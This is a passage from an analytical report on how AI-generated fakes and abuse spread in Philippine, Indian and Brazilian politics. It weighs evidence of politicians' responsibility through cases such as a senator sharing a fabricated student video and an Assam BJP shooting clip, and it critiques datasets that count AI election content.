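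Other operations started without a client. Twinmark Media Enterprises ran pages that copied celebrity gossip to earn advertising money. Shortly before the 2019 election season, Facebook removed 220 of its pages, 73 accounts and 29 Instagram accounts. Many people had assumed that the government was paying the company to support Duterte. Former employees said that Twinmark had tried political content in 2016 and found that pro-Duterte stories got more clicks than stories about his rivals. Ong and Cabañes estimated that it may have earned 400 million pesos (about €7 million) from Google and Facebook advertising over four years.

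Twinmark's motives changed after Duterte won. It sought and gained political clients, and bought Facebook groups and pages with large followings. Before that, Duterte had benefited from its work but, if the employees are right, nobody had sponsored it.

Daniel Cristiano dos Santos, the driver who makes Brazil's "Dona Maria" videos, also describes a business with no electoral aim. But Santos works alone, so this account doesn't show how larger pro-Bolsonaro pages and messaging groups organise their work or pay people.

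### Local vloggers and AI in the Philippines

Lanuza and colleagues did fieldwork from October 2024 to March 2025 in Laoag, a stronghold of the Marcos family, and in Cebu City. In Laoag, groups of vloggers arranged sponsorships and political work for their members, as advertising firms do in Manila. Payment was usually informal, in cash, favours or Facebook Stars, virtual gifts that creators can turn into money. Facebook's public library of political advertisements was little help because most sponsored posts went through personal or entertainment accounts not registered as political, so the researchers had to ask local media workers about the going rates.

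Many vloggers needed no contract or orders. Lanuza and colleagues found that people could coordinate through a shared regional identity, in which being from Ilocos meant being loyal to the Marcoses. The same person might be a civic volunteer, a lifestyle vlogger and a campaign endorser. If that person receives Facebook Stars for a post they would have made anyway, it is hard to say whether they are working for the politician.

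Before the campaign, the team mostly saw AI used for cartoon-like pictures in politicians' holiday greetings and similar posts. During the campaign, it saw AI used in coordinated, more sophisticated attacks on particular camps, and then in larger operations between the main national factions.

AI can now do some of the writing that operators once needed people for. In 2018 the strategists preferred human writers to automated accounts. One compared bots to the zombies in *Game of Thrones*, calling them "stupid and obvious and easily killed". A troll-farm employee told the journalist Regine Cabato in 2019 that stricter platforms had forced staff to customise their messages and fill fake accounts with non-political posts. Cabato, who wrote the Influence Industry Project's account of the 2025 elections, reports that AI now automates customised text. This mostly threatens the jobs of low-paid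 commenters. Strategists still have to find clients and decide what to say. The public relations firm whose ChatGPT use OpenAI exposed in 2025 fits the agency model that Ong and Cabañes described.

The influencers may be harder to replace, since their value lies in followers who trust them. Georgina built up an account of inspirational quotes long before she sold space on it to politicians. Ong and Cabbuag explain in *Pseudonymous Influencers and Horny “Alts” in the Philippines* that parody, meme and love-quote accounts escape fact-checkers because they mostly boost messages and spread few false stories. An AI-made cartoon mocking a reporter would also escape, since it makes no claim a fact-checker could test.

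### Party workers, volunteers and enthusiasts in India

Swati Chaturvedi interviewed several trolls for her 2016 book on the BJP, *I Am a Troll*. Di Meco quotes the book's description of the party's social media cell as "a tight, efficient group of paid engineers, party workers and volunteers". Only the members on a payroll would leave a financial record.

One young man who worked for the cell was attracted by more than money. He told Chaturvedi that using a computer "is so easy and gives me so much power". His remark is about status and doesn't show that anyone ordered a particular attack. The book's "hit list" allegation does concern orders, but the cell's former head denied it. An opposition member of parliament told Di Meco that IT cells were "mostly unofficial but fully supported by the ruling party". As a politician from a rival party, she can describe the attacks but is less able to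 see who directs them.

Lanuza and colleagues borrow the term "shadow politics" from the media scholar Sahana Udupa for campaigns that have both an official organisation and an unofficial one. *"Deal" of the Day*, by Udupa and Oeendrila Lahiri Gerold, concerns people on the far edge of the unofficial side. It examines the online "auctions" of Muslim women, including the Sulli Deals and Bulli Bai apps. Udupa and Gerold could not reach the perpetrators, so they analysed Telegram posts and interviewed women who had been targeted and journalists who had investigated the auctions.

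The Telegram groups mixed anti-Muslim videos and sexual jokes with occasional career tips for young people. Udupa and Gerold argue that participants treated the abuse as "fun", which helped it spread. Hardliners in this scene, known as "trads", despise "raitas", the Hindu nationalists they consider too soft. The groups also criticised leaders they saw as moderate, which makes it less likely that the party controlled them, because an operator working for a party would normally avoid criticising its leaders. But Udupa and Gerold also think the party's digital strategies draw in large numbers of new supporters, which makes it difficult to tell spontaneous popularity from manufactured popularity.

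Basu, in *Porn, Protests, and Politics*, found motives even less connected to political campaigns. Basu collected images (some made with AI), videos and users' comments from pornographic sites and forums. Many videos were presented as showing women from the Shaheen Bagh protests, a sit-in by Muslim women in Delhi in 2019 and 2020 against a new citizenship law. Most of the women shown were not Indian, and only a hijab connected them with the protesters. Basu argues that Hindu nationalist politics has shaped these users' sexual fantasies, whereas most earlier research asked how pornography affects politics.

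The government's own ban on pornography may have helped. After it blocked more than 800 sites in 2018, people relied more on one another for clips, which brought users looking for pornography into contact with people doing political work online. Someone who forwards a degrading image of a Muslim activist in such a group may want arousal, approval or a political victory, and doesn't need to be paid or told to do it. But Basu infers these motives from their posts, and anonymous posters may be performing for one another.

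### What operators leave out

Ong and Cabañes promised their informants anonymity, said they did not intend to name politicians, and deliberately obscured some details of the campaigns. Few people would have talked otherwise, but the anonymity also means that no one can ask a client to respond to a strategist's account. The informants also did not reveal who financed the campaigns, the fact that would most directly identify a sponsor.

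The interviews cannot measure the size of the trade either. Twenty people recruited through one another might be most of the strategists in Manila or a small clique. The interviews also cannot establish what proportion of abusive posts come from paid workers, since unpaid posters are the least likely to be in the sample. Even an informant who named a politician would be only one witness, with a reason to shift the blame upwards.

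The interviews are more useful for suggesting where to look for proof. An investigator in the governor's case could ask for the strategist's communications plan, the list of accounts the firm recruited and the rules for paying bonuses. The investigator should also talk to the governor's junior staff, especially those who have left.

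## What officials do in public: sharing, disowning and appointing

A politician's public acts are easier to check than an anonymous strategist's story because reporters can date a post, keep a copy and ask the politician about it. The most revealing acts are sharing a fake, disowning a fake, coining a label for a group of enemies, and giving a job to someone with a record of abusive posts. In Nyst and Monaco's terms, a party executes abuse when it posts it from its own account, and a leader endorses abuse by sharing or praising someone else's.

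### A senator shares a fake interview

In February 2025 the Philippine House of Representatives impeached Vice President Sara Duterte on charges that included misusing confidential funds, which she denies. The Senate, which was due to try her, returned the case to the House on 10 June over doubts about its constitutionality. Four days later a Facebook page called AY GRABE posted a 29-second video in which an interviewer asks three young men in the street whether they support the impeachment. One says it is politically motivated. Another asks why anyone would single out the vice president when other offices have confidential funds too.

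None of these people existed, and AY GRABE did not hide it. According to VERA Files' *Clip of students calling VP Sara impeachment ‘selective justice’ is AI-GENERATED* (2025), the page advertises that it makes its content with AI. The post carried the hashtag #AI, a Meta label and a visible watermark from Veo, Google's video generator. VERA Files used Google's detector for SynthID, an invisible watermark, and found it in 23 of the video's 29 seconds, covering the whole interview.

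On 15 June Senator Ronald "Bato" dela Rosa, who led the national police during Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs, shared the video on Facebook. Sebastian Duterte, the mayor of Davao City and the vice president's brother, shared it the same day (Cruz, 2025, *Progressive, IT groups criticize a senator for spreading AI-generated 'fake news'*). Dela Rosa's post quickly drew millions of views, and many users believed the students were real, according to the fact-checking project Tsek.ph. By 18 June, VERA Files counted 8.6 million views and 57,100 shares across all the re-uploads. These totals don't show how much of the audience came through the two politicians' posts.

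Dela Rosa's caption suggested that he may not have known the video was AI-generated. When users told him, he replied that the message was what mattered, without conceding that they were right or deleting the post. "Even if it's AI…I agree with the point," he said, according to the news agency AFP, as quoted in Fortune. The vice president told reporters that sharing an AI video was fine as long as nobody profited from it. Claire Castro, the presidential palace's press officer, accused the politicians of spreading fake news. Raoul Manuel, a left-wing congressman, told Cruz that a senator who couldn't assess a Facebook video should not sit as a judge in the impeachment trial. The video's creator told AFP that the opinions came from real students.

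The clip was political fakery rather than harassment, because the students were invented and it degraded nobody. A page with no declared link to a politician made it, a senator shared it with his audience, and the politician who stood to gain defended the practice. A fake clip of a real journalist could spread the same way. If that clip accused the journalist of something specific, Dela Rosa's excuse would be weaker, because the "point" would be a false accusation. The excuse would work just as well for a cartoon insult.

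The public record indicates that dela Rosa endorsed the video. His first share may have been a mistake, but he defended it after learning of the doubts about the video. Sebastian Duterte also endorsed the video by sharing it, though the reports include no explanation from him. Sara Duterte approved of sharing such videos, a weaker endorsement. Nothing public shows that any of them ordered or paid for the video, and only evidence about the accounts could show whether AY GRABE belonged to a network.

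Supporters of the impeachment trial also made AI videos. One of them, Bernard Senocip, told AFP that AI characters let people express opinions while avoiding criticism. Fortune doesn't name any politician who shared his video, so there is no basis for grading the vice president's opponents.

### A party disowns a video on its own account

In Assam, a state in north-east India, the BJP posted AI-generated abuse from its own account and then blamed one of its workers. Chief Minister Himanta Biswa Sarma had spent weeks attacking "Miyas", a derogatory term for Muslims of Bengali origin that some of them have reclaimed. On 27 January 2026 he told journalists that people should "give the Miya trouble", for example by underpaying rickshaw drivers. He later said he had been referring to illegal immigrants from Bangladesh.

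On 7 February the Assam BJP's account on X posted an 18-second video with the caption "Point blank shot". The fact-checking site Alt News describes it as apparently real footage of Sarma with an air rifle, cut together with AI-generated images of two men in skullcaps and beards being shot at. The on-screen text included "No mercy". ThePrint's *BJP leadership told Assam unit to kill Himanta shooting video* (2026) identifies one of the men as Gaurav Gogoi, the leader of the Congress party in Assam, while other reports describe the pair only as Muslims. The video had more than a million views before it disappeared.

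Congress condemned the video on 8 February and said that it "cannot be dismissed as random troll content". On 9 February Asaduddin Owaisi, who leads a mainly Muslim party, filed a police complaint against Sarma, who replied that he knew nothing about any video and was ready to go to jail. By 12 February, about five days after the video was posted, the Assam BJP had removed Ron Bikash Gaurav, one of four co-convenors of its social media team. The state party's president, Dilip Saikia, called the post "immature" and "unauthorised" in an interview with The Indian Express, Scroll reports.

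Saikia said that co-convenors could post routine items, such as greetings, themselves, but needed permission for sensitive material from Ranjib Sarma, who was in charge of social media, or from the chief minister's office. The team's convenor, Biswajit Khound, said that party volunteers made all the content and that no private agency took part. The party's chief spokesperson told ThePrint that Gaurav had created the video and posted it without permission.

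These statements amount to a confession about who made the video, so a politician can't blame a marketing firm or an anonymous fan. The only open question is who approved it. The record therefore supports grading the party's role as execution on Healey's scale. If Saikia is right, the closest match is "rogue-conducted", the grade for an employee who acts against orders.

The party's version has some support, since the party had a rule about approval and punished someone for breaking it. Social media workers in the Assam BJP have also defied their leaders before. In 2019, before generative AI, police arrested two of them over posts against the then BJP chief minister, according to Outlook India's *Assam BJP's Social Media Team Members Arrested For Posts Against CM*. But in September 2025 the same X account had posted a 31-second clip that imagined "Assam without BJP" as a state overrun by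 Muslims, which was also removed after an outcry. A second incident within five months makes it harder to believe that the party's checks were strict. Messages between Gaurav and the two offices that could approve posts would settle the matter, but nobody has published them.

BJP sources told ThePrint that the order to delete the video and punish the person responsible came from the party's central leadership. The video had gone up while Prime Minister Modi was visiting Malaysia, a Muslim-majority country, and an opposition member of parliament had sent it to the Malaysian prime minister. ThePrint does not report that the visit prompted the order.

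A senior BJP functionary in Delhi, speaking anonymously, told ThePrint that Gaurav seemed to have been "carried away by the narrative that has been building up in the state". The functionary added that "there are several handles (unofficial non-BJP ones) that post such stuff", but that the party itself could not indulge in such things. This may simply describe supporters whom the party does not control, or it may mean that the mistake was using the official account and that the same video on a fan page would have caused the party no trouble. The functionary objected on grounds of party decorum and offered no plan to discourage the unofficial accounts. That is evidence of tolerance, not control, and is closest to what Healey calls "state-ignored".

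ThePrint says that the party suspended Gaurav and sent him a notice demanding an explanation, but India Today NE's *Assam BJP expels man behind controversial 'point-blank shot' video* (2026) says that it expelled him. The difference matters because the party can quietly lift a suspension. Gaurav thanked "the Right Wing community" for standing by him "like a wall of strength", so the punishment may have done little harm to his reputation among the people whose approval he wanted.

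Sarma told a television interviewer, "I have not seen any such video", and denied having deleted one. No public evidence contradicts him. But the video used his face and slogans less than two weeks after he had urged people to make life hard for the group it targeted, and the functionary in Delhi blamed the mood in the state. These facts make it arguable that Sarma incited the video, but not that he directed it. He later criticised the video only narrowly, saying that he and the BJP opposed anything against Assamese Muslims and that the picture should have made clear the difference between Bangladeshi and Indian Muslims.

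The courts have not decided any of this. On 16 February the Supreme Court declined to hear three petitions over Sarma's alleged hate speech, including one from the Communist Party of India (Marxist), and told the petitioners to go to Assam's high court, the Gauhati High Court. Chief Justice Surya Kant rejected their lawyer's request for a court in another state and accused the petitioners of a "calculated" effort to undermine high courts, The Wire (2026) reports. On 26 February the High Court issued notice to Sarma but declined to immediately order him to stop making such remarks, according to NewsDrum.

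The scholar Hiren Gohain and two others have asked the High Court for an inquiry into the speeches and the video. In an affidavit filed in late May, Sarma argued that the petitioners had relied on isolated lines from newspapers. He asked for full transcripts and urged the court to dismiss the petitions. A police case over the allegations, Dispur No. 76/2026, was still under investigation at that point, according to Northeast Now (2026). Police had closed a separate complaint after reportedly finding no offence they could investigate without a court's permission. The High Court has listed the petitions for 6 August 2026 (Upadhyay, 2026, *'Hate Speech' PILs*), which appears to be the latest step on the public record. The open police case is not a finding against Sarma, and closing it would not clear him completely, since the police work for the state government he heads.

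### The prime minister's label and the party's memes

In his Independence Day speech on 15 August 2026, Modi warned of "dimaagi Naxals". Naxals are India's Maoist insurgents, and *dimaagi* means "of the mind", so the phrase describes people who think like insurgents but don't carry weapons. Modi said that the state had defeated the armed Naxals but that the others were looking for chances to create violence. He said the audience must identify and "isolate them", in The Wire's translation, but he named nobody. The News Minute's *‘Dimaagi Naxals’* reports that Jairam Ramesh, a general secretary of Congress, called Modi a "master abuser" who had previously used the term "urban Naxals" for political opponents.

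Two days later Kiren Rijiju, a minister in Modi's government, linked the term to named people. He defined it as covering people who support Maoists, reject the constitution or stand with separatists, then posted a video of the jailed activist Sharjeel Imam under the hashtag #DimagiNaxal. In the post, he accused the lawyer and politician Kapil Sibal of trying to save Imam and asked P. Chidambaram, a senior Congress politician, whether he supported Imam's statement.

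The BJP's state units then used the label in jokes about violence, which Alt News (2026) collected. On 27 August the Karnataka unit posted a film scene of a gunman shooting his enemies, with the gunman labelled as the party's state units and the victims as "Dimagi Naxals". The same day the Chhattisgarh unit posted a web series scene in which a gangster repeatedly slaps a student. By 31 August, units in Himachal Pradesh, West Bengal and Telangana had posted memes about slapping, "bashing" and "battering" such people.

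Most of these posts were edited film clips, not AI-generated abuse, and their victims were fictional characters. They matter here because the state units posted them openly under the party's name, which is evidence that the units were directly responsible. The Karnataka unit's post was a joint one with the units in Delhi, Goa, and Jammu and Kashmir. Instagram adds another account to a joint post only after its operator accepts an invitation, so whoever ran the other three accounts agreed to appear.

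It is weaker evidence about Modi. His speech did not call for violence, and a party's branches will repeat any catchy phrase from its leader. Supporters made a similar defence online. According to Mathrubhumi's *PM Modi’s ‘dimagi Naxal’ remark triggers fierce Left-Right battle on social media*, one argued on Instagram that Modi had used two words and named nobody, so anyone who took offence must have recognised themselves. But Modi did ask the country to isolate a group defined by its thoughts, and within two weeks party accounts were showing that group being shot and beaten. This supports incitement at most, and the case is weaker than the one against Sarma because the target is so vague. It would be stronger if Modi's earlier labels had set off similar campaigns. Rijiju did single people out, but Alt News reports no wave of attacks on Sibal or Chidambaram afterwards.

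The Punjab unit went furthest, posting an AI-generated video in which an angry parent slaps the state's chief minister, Bhagwant Mann, in a government school while Arvind Kejriwal, the leader of Mann's Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), looks on. Alt News includes the video in the same series of violent posts. However, NDTV's *Punjab BJP Deletes AI Video Showing Bhagwant Mann Being Slapped* does not mention the "Naxal" label and connects the video with the state election due in 2027, so it may have been an ordinary campaign attack.

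The Punjab BJP posted this synthetic abuse of a real person from its official account, then deleted the video after criticism. Its president, Kewal Singh Dhillon, said that he had not seen it and had great respect for Mann, adding, "If there is any such video, I condemn it". Sarma had given much the same answer in February. Dhillon may well not have seen the video, since a state party president doesn't approve every post. But he could have found out within minutes whether the unit's account had posted it, so his "if" is hard to take seriously. NDTV reports no punishment for whoever posted the video.

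Charanjit Singh Channi, a former Congress chief minister of Punjab, also condemned the video, and added that he would object just as much if a genuine video surfaced and a laboratory then declared it fake. The remark was a dig at Mann's government, and it suggests that politicians in Punjab already expect one another to dismiss genuine videos as AI fakes.

### Appointments as a reward

In mid-August 2026, Deepak Mhaskey replaced Amit Malviya as head of the BJP's national social media team. Mhaskey is a former chemistry professor who had led the party's IT cell in Chhattisgarh. Four new co-convenors joined him, and Mehrotra examined the records of all five in *BJP promises ‘positive content’*. Most of the posts in question predate generative AI or do not involve it.

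Mhaskey told reporters that he would fight the opposition's "fake narrative", which he said used AI to twist facts, and promised "positive content". A former colleague, Sunil Pillai, described him as a meticulous manager who dislikes misleading claims. In 2018 Mhaskey said that volunteers in the party's WhatsApp groups could write their own messages if they stayed aligned with the party's "thoughts and ambitions". A party that recruits and trains people and leaves the wording to them gains from whatever they write without ordering any particular message. Recruiting and training volunteers for an abusive campaign would go beyond endorsement in Nyst and Monaco's scheme, but Mhaskey's remark doesn't show that these groups carried abuse.

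The records and replies of the four co-convenors vary:

| Co-convenor | What Mehrotra reports | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Priti Gandhi | Called herself a "huge" fan of Nathuram Godse, Mahatma Gandhi's assassin, in 2012, according to a screenshot; shared a doctored video of men with swords in 2021 and left it up | Had not answered |
| Arun Yadav | Lost his post as head of the Haryana IT cell in 2022 after an outcry over a 2017 post about the Prophet; fact-checkers later found other misleading posts | Had not answered; in 2022 he said that the old post was a response to a politician's remarks about Hindu gods |
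| Alok Bhatt | Wrote abusively about a woman politician in 2012, according to posts now in circulation | Refused to speak |
| Shivanand Dwivedi | Party researcher and biographer of the senior BJP leader Amit Shah; Mehrotra reports no abusive posts | Said he wanted to do "good work" and denied deleting posts |

The BJP dropped Yadav in 2022 when an old post became embarrassing, then gave him a bigger job four years later. A worker such as Gaurav might conclude that a removal is temporary. But the party may have valued Yadav's experience of running digital campaigns in several states and thought four years was punishment enough.

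Bhatt does not appear to have held any official post in the BJP before his appointment. Yet Malviya, the head of the IT cell, said when congratulating the new team that he had had the privilege of "working closely with each of them over the last decade". If that was more than politeness, he had a long working relationship with a commentator who looked independent. He did not say in the message what the work was. Priti Gandhi followed a similar path. The party noticed her large pro-Modi following around 2013 and enlisted her as a volunteer.

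These appointments suggest that the BJP's leadership endorses the people it appointed. That is a weaker claim than saying it endorses any particular post, because a party can hire someone for their reach and dislike half of what they have written. The appointments also make it harder for the party to deny responsibility for future abusive posts by Bhatt, who was a private citizen last year and is now a national office-holder.

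The new appointees' old posts are becoming harder to check. Alt News found that Mhaskey's X account went from 6,905 posts to 5,563 in less than a day, a loss of about 19%. Dwivedi's fell from roughly 10,800 to 10,200. Gandhi's and Bhatt's accounts had disappeared by 21 August. Mehrotra notes that a falling count doesn't show what someone deleted or why, and new office-holders in any party have reason to delete old posts. Still, an investigator comparing an appointee's posts with a past attack needs copies made before the promotion.

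### Opposition parties and Brazilian politicians

Most of these Indian examples come from the BJP, partly because it governs the country and many states, so journalists watch its accounts closely. Its rivals have used similar methods. In September 2025 the Congress party's unit in Bihar posted an AI-generated video in which Modi's late mother appears to him in a dream and scolds him over his politics. The BJP called it an insult to her memory, and Congress replied that a mother correcting her son was no insult. The Patna High Court ordered the video removed. Congress posted it from an official account, so the grade is execution, as it is for the Punjab BJP. Congress has less room to blame a junior worker, however, because it defended its video, whereas Dhillon disowned the one in Punjab.

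AAP, Mann's party, is in opposition nationally but governs Punjab. The Reporters' Collective (2026) found that since October 2025 the party had claimed copyright in at least 48 Facebook videos and posts by journalists who criticised it. Four pages came down after copyright notices, and a fifth after a notice from the Punjab police. Together the five had more than three million followers. In August Kejriwal accused Modi's government of targeting social media users. The copyright claims involve neither AI nor abuse, but they show another way to silence a reporter. A party that uses this method can't deny its role, because it has to identify itself to claim copyright.

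In Brazil, a well-known case of a politician sharing a forgery did not depend on AI. Two days before the first round of São Paulo's mayoral election in October 2024, the right-wing candidate Pablo Marçal posted on Instagram a medical report that supposedly linked his left-wing rival Guilherme Boulos to cocaine use. Police experts found that the doctor's signature was false. Marçal denied forging the document, but he was responsible for spreading it, whoever made it, and the record supports a finding of at least endorsement. The post alone does not show who forged the report or whether Marçal knew it was forged.

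There is less evidence connecting politicians to the Dona Maria videos. To give a politician in the Bolsonaro camp even Nyst and Monaco's lowest grade, Lula's allies would have to point to something that politician did, such as reposting a video, praising Santos or offering him a job.

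## Collections of AI-generated abuse and what they leave out

A reporter can learn a good deal about one party by tracing a single deleted video. To learn what AI-generated abuse usually looks like and whom it targets, researchers collect and sort hundreds of posts. Their findings depend heavily on where they collect the posts.

### Anti-Muslim images in India

The main Indian collection is the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India*. The Center, a research group based in Washington, DC, gathered 1,326 AI-generated images and videos that 297 public accounts had posted in Hindi or English between May 2023 and May 2025. Its researchers checked each post by hand and kept only those that made an explicitly hateful reference to Muslims.

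The researchers found four main themes. Some posts sexualised Muslim women. Others dehumanised Muslims, for example by drawing them as snakes in skullcaps. Some illustrated conspiracy theories such as "Rail Jihad", the claim that Muslims are sabotaging India's trains. Others made violence attractive, sometimes in the gentle style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Such posts were rare until June 2024. They peaked in September 2024, when the "Rail Jihad" theory was circulating, and again in March 2025, when Ghibli-style pictures were widely popular. According to Scroll, the researchers see the posts as a faster and more polished version of older photoshopped abuse.

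These numbers don't measure how common such posts are in India, because the Center used purposive sampling, which means choosing cases for a reason instead of at random. It looked for accounts with a consistent record of hateful posts, many followers and high engagement, so it was bound to find a lot of hate. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *New Report* (2025) describes these as Hindu nationalist accounts with a documented history of targeting religious minorities. Estimating how common the posts are would take a random sample of all posts, or of the posts that users actually see, which outsiders can seldom get. The true total could be far higher than 1,326, since the study left out WhatsApp, YouTube, most Indian languages and all the accounts it didn't select. The study also doesn't show whether Hindu nationalists make more of this material than their opponents do, because it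 didn't collect posts from their opponents.

The collection averages about 4.5 posts per account over two years. Even accounts chosen for their hostility seem to have posted AI-generated attacks on Muslims only occasionally, unless the researchers missed many of them. The rise in mid-2024 is probably real, since better tools arrived at about the same time. But choosing currently active and popular accounts tends to exaggerate growth, because it leaves out accounts that were busy in 2023 and have since closed.

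The engagement figures need more care. The report gives a total of 27.3 million and says in one place that Instagram drove the most engagement, but in another that X accounted for the overwhelming share. Both statements are correct, because they use different measures:

| Platform | Posts | Likes, comments and shares | Total engagement as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 509 | about 773,000 | 24.9 million |
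| Instagram | 462 | about 1.87 million | 2.32 million |
| Facebook | 355 | about 143,000 | 152,100 |

The total for X includes 24.1 million views. Instagram's total is about 450,000 higher than its likes, comments and shares combined, so it probably includes some views too, although the report's definition doesn't mention them. Views make up about 90% of the 27.3 million. The average Instagram post drew about 4,000 likes, comments and shares, and the average X post about 1,500.

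The study's most quoted finding is that sexualised images of Muslim women drew 6.7 million "interactions", more than any other theme. But all 1,326 posts received only about 2.8 million likes, comments and shares, so at least 3.9 million of the 6.7 million must be views. A view takes no effort and implies no approval. The sexualised posts may still have been the most popular, but a theme can also have the highest total because it contains more posts or because X showed its posts to more people.

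The researchers also reported 187 posts to the platforms for breaking their rules. Only one, on X, had come down when the study was published. The Center judged the posts by a United Nations definition of hate speech, while the platforms apply their own rules. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but probably not for clear cases such as a picture of Muslims as snakes.

The study found that Hindu nationalist media outlets, notably OpIndia, Sudarshan News and Panchjanya, played a central part in making and spreading the images. These intermediaries have names and editors, so they are easier to question than anonymous accounts. But the figures don't connect the outlets' choice of pictures to any politician's wishes. The BJP may gain from hostility to Muslims, and its own state units have posted similar material, but this doesn't show who runs the other accounts.

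The collection also mixes invented women with real ones, including journalists and activists shown in fabricated pornography. An Al Jazeera article republished by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate begins with Samreen Ayoub, a freelance model from Indian-administered Kashmir, who learned about a deepfake video of herself when a friend sent it to her from Instagram. The video falsely called her brother her pimp, according to The Canary's *Muslim women in India victims of AI-fuelled hate propaganda* (2026). Ayoub described it as a "digital lynching". Engagement totals miss most of this harm. A clip that only a woman's relatives and neighbours see could harm her more than a cartoon of a stranger that gets a million views, but it would barely register in a data set.

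### Indian election videos from official and unofficial pages

A smaller Indian collection covers several parties. For *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules*, the fact-checking team at the news site The Quint searched by keyword for AI-generated videos about the elections in Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. It found 19 that circulated between January and April 2026. Neither the people who posted them nor the platforms had labelled any as AI-generated. Some of the videos may predate the government's labelling rules, which took effect on 20 February, but the Election Commission had also told parties to label such material.

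Official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), a Tamil party, posted several of the 19. Many were ordinary advertising about manifestos and welfare schemes, and others were jokes, including a dance-off between Chief Minister Sarma and a rival. The attacks from official accounts were fairly mild. The Assam BJP showed the Congress politicians Rahul Gandhi and Gaurav Gogoi laughing and then running away from an angry public, and Congress's Assam unit used AI visuals against Sarma's government.

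The harsher videos of Gogoi came from pages with names like "assam.stories" and "just.assam.vibes". Some put him in a skullcap, and the pages often insinuated that he favours Muslims over other Assamese. There is only poor evidence that the party mocks its opponents itself and leaves the religious attacks to fan pages. Nineteen videos found by keyword are too few to establish a pattern, and the Assam BJP has made the same attack under its own name, so it has less need for fan pages to do it. Chowdhury's investigation for the fact-checking site BOOM, *Cheap, Fast, Cinematic* (2025), found an AI video from the party's state unit in which Gogoi leads a procession of people in skullcaps and burqas.

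Chowdhury also describes an AI-generated video that spread after a car explosion killed 15 people in Delhi on 10 November 2025. Within hours, WhatsApp groups in northern India were sharing the clip, which showed Muslim men in lab coats preparing ricin, a poison, to contaminate vegetable markets and kill Hindus. It had no watermark or named source. Days earlier, police in Gujarat had reported foiling a ricin plot but had released few details, and the clip filled the gaps with AI-generated scenes. A similar video appeared on a Facebook page called Phir Ek Baar Modi Sarkar ("Once again, a Modi government"), which mostly promotes the BJP.

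Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, told Chowdhury that political actors benefit from such propaganda "without official fingerprints". He also said that anyone can make a fake and politicians can then "launder it by resharing". Senator dela Rosa's post of the invented students is an example. In the ricin case, no politician is known to have shared the clip. Naming a page after a Modi slogan is good evidence of the owner's sympathies, but enthusiasts choose such names as readily as party workers do, and BOOM does not identify the page's owner.

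### Brazil's counts, from 2024 to the October 2026 election

Brazil has better numbers than India because monitoring groups there counted AI content during two election campaigns. For the October 2024 municipal elections, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched for such content from 1 May to 27 October. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* reports 78 cases in 67 cities, with 65 of the cases targeting mayoral candidates.

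Its researchers assumed that people who make harmful deepfakes don't announce them, so they looked for discussion of deepfakes instead. They tracked the words "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence" in news alerts and on social media, and monitored 290 public WhatsApp groups and 815 official candidate profiles. This method finds fakes that somebody noticed and named, so it misses those that fooled everyone who saw them. It also picks up genuine recordings that somebody called fake.

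The count therefore includes "alleged" cases. In Fortaleza, a leaked recording appeared to capture the mayoral candidate André Fernandes discussing payments to pastors and community leaders for votes. Fernandes said it was a deepfake and accused his opponent of making it. He had offered no proof by the time DFRLab published, and an analysis for the fact-checking project Comprova was inconclusive. In about a fifth of the 78 cases, the researchers couldn't obtain the original material.

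The most common type, with 27 cases, was an accusation of crime or misconduct against a candidate. Ten cases involved imitations of journalists or news programmes, and sometimes the candidates who benefited posted the fakes themselves. Ricardo Lages, a mayoral candidate in Maranhão, posted a video on his Instagram account in which a fake William Bonner, then Brazil's best-known newsreader, promoted his campaign.

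Five of the 78 cases (6%) were pornographic, and all five targeted women running for office. In one, an X account posted two fake images of Tabata Amaral, a congresswoman running for mayor of São Paulo, one with Playboy bunny ears, and the post received 2,200 likes. Five is probably an undercount. Authorities had received complaints about 49 of the 78 cases, so the collection leans towards targets who went public. A candidate accused of corruption has good reason to say publicly that the video is fake, and six candidates paid for advertisements to say so, but a woman who finds a fake nude of herself may reasonably decide that complaining would only lead more people to look for it.

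There are several overlapping counts of AI-generated political content for Brazil's 2026 general election. Agência Lupa and the São Paulo university FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election*. Jornal de Brasília's *Levantamento aponta uso indevido de IA em conteúdos políticos* (2026) covers a study that found 413 AI-made political pieces between 1 January and 16 August. Lupa's VigIA project then followed the official campaign, which began on 16 August. Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) covers the campaign's first eleven days, and Bezerra's *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (2026) covers the period to 28 September. The Rio Times' *Brazil Study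 Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) gives the total on the eve of the runoff between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro.

| Reported by | Period | What the researchers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | May to October 2024 | Confirmed or alleged deepfakes about local candidates | 78 |
| OECD | February to June 2026 | Viral AI-made political videos and images | At least 40 |
| Jornal de Brasília | 1 January to 16 August 2026 | AI-made political pieces | 413 |
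| A Crítica | 16 to 26 August 2026 | Suspect posts in which Lupa found AI | 282 |
| Bezerra | 16 August to 28 September 2026 | Suspect posts in which Lupa found AI | 920 |
| The Rio Times | 16 August to 24 October 2026 | AI-made election posts | 1,423 |

DFRLab counted suspected deepfakes about local candidates, while Lupa counted AI content of any kind, including a campaign's own flattering pictures. Their figures therefore do not show that deepfakes multiplied eighteenfold between 2024 and 2026. The counts of 40 and 413 cover overlapping months and differ about tenfold, partly because one study required a post to have gone viral. AI content has surely become more common in Brazil, but the size of the increase is unknown. *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (Agência Brasil, 2026) reports Lupa's own comparison, a 308% rise in AI-made fakes, which at least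 comes from a single organisation.

Lupa's method in 2026 was stricter than DFRLab's in 2024, although Beatriz Farrugia was responsible for both reports. Lupa's team gathered suspicious posts, ran them through three detection tools with a laboratory at the University of Campinas, and then reviewed the results. By 28 September it had collected 1,941 suspicious posts and analysed 972, of which 920 (95%) used AI. That high share suggests that the team mostly collected posts that already looked artificial, and it may have missed the most convincing fakes. Detection tools had also often failed in the Lupa and FAAP study earlier in the year.

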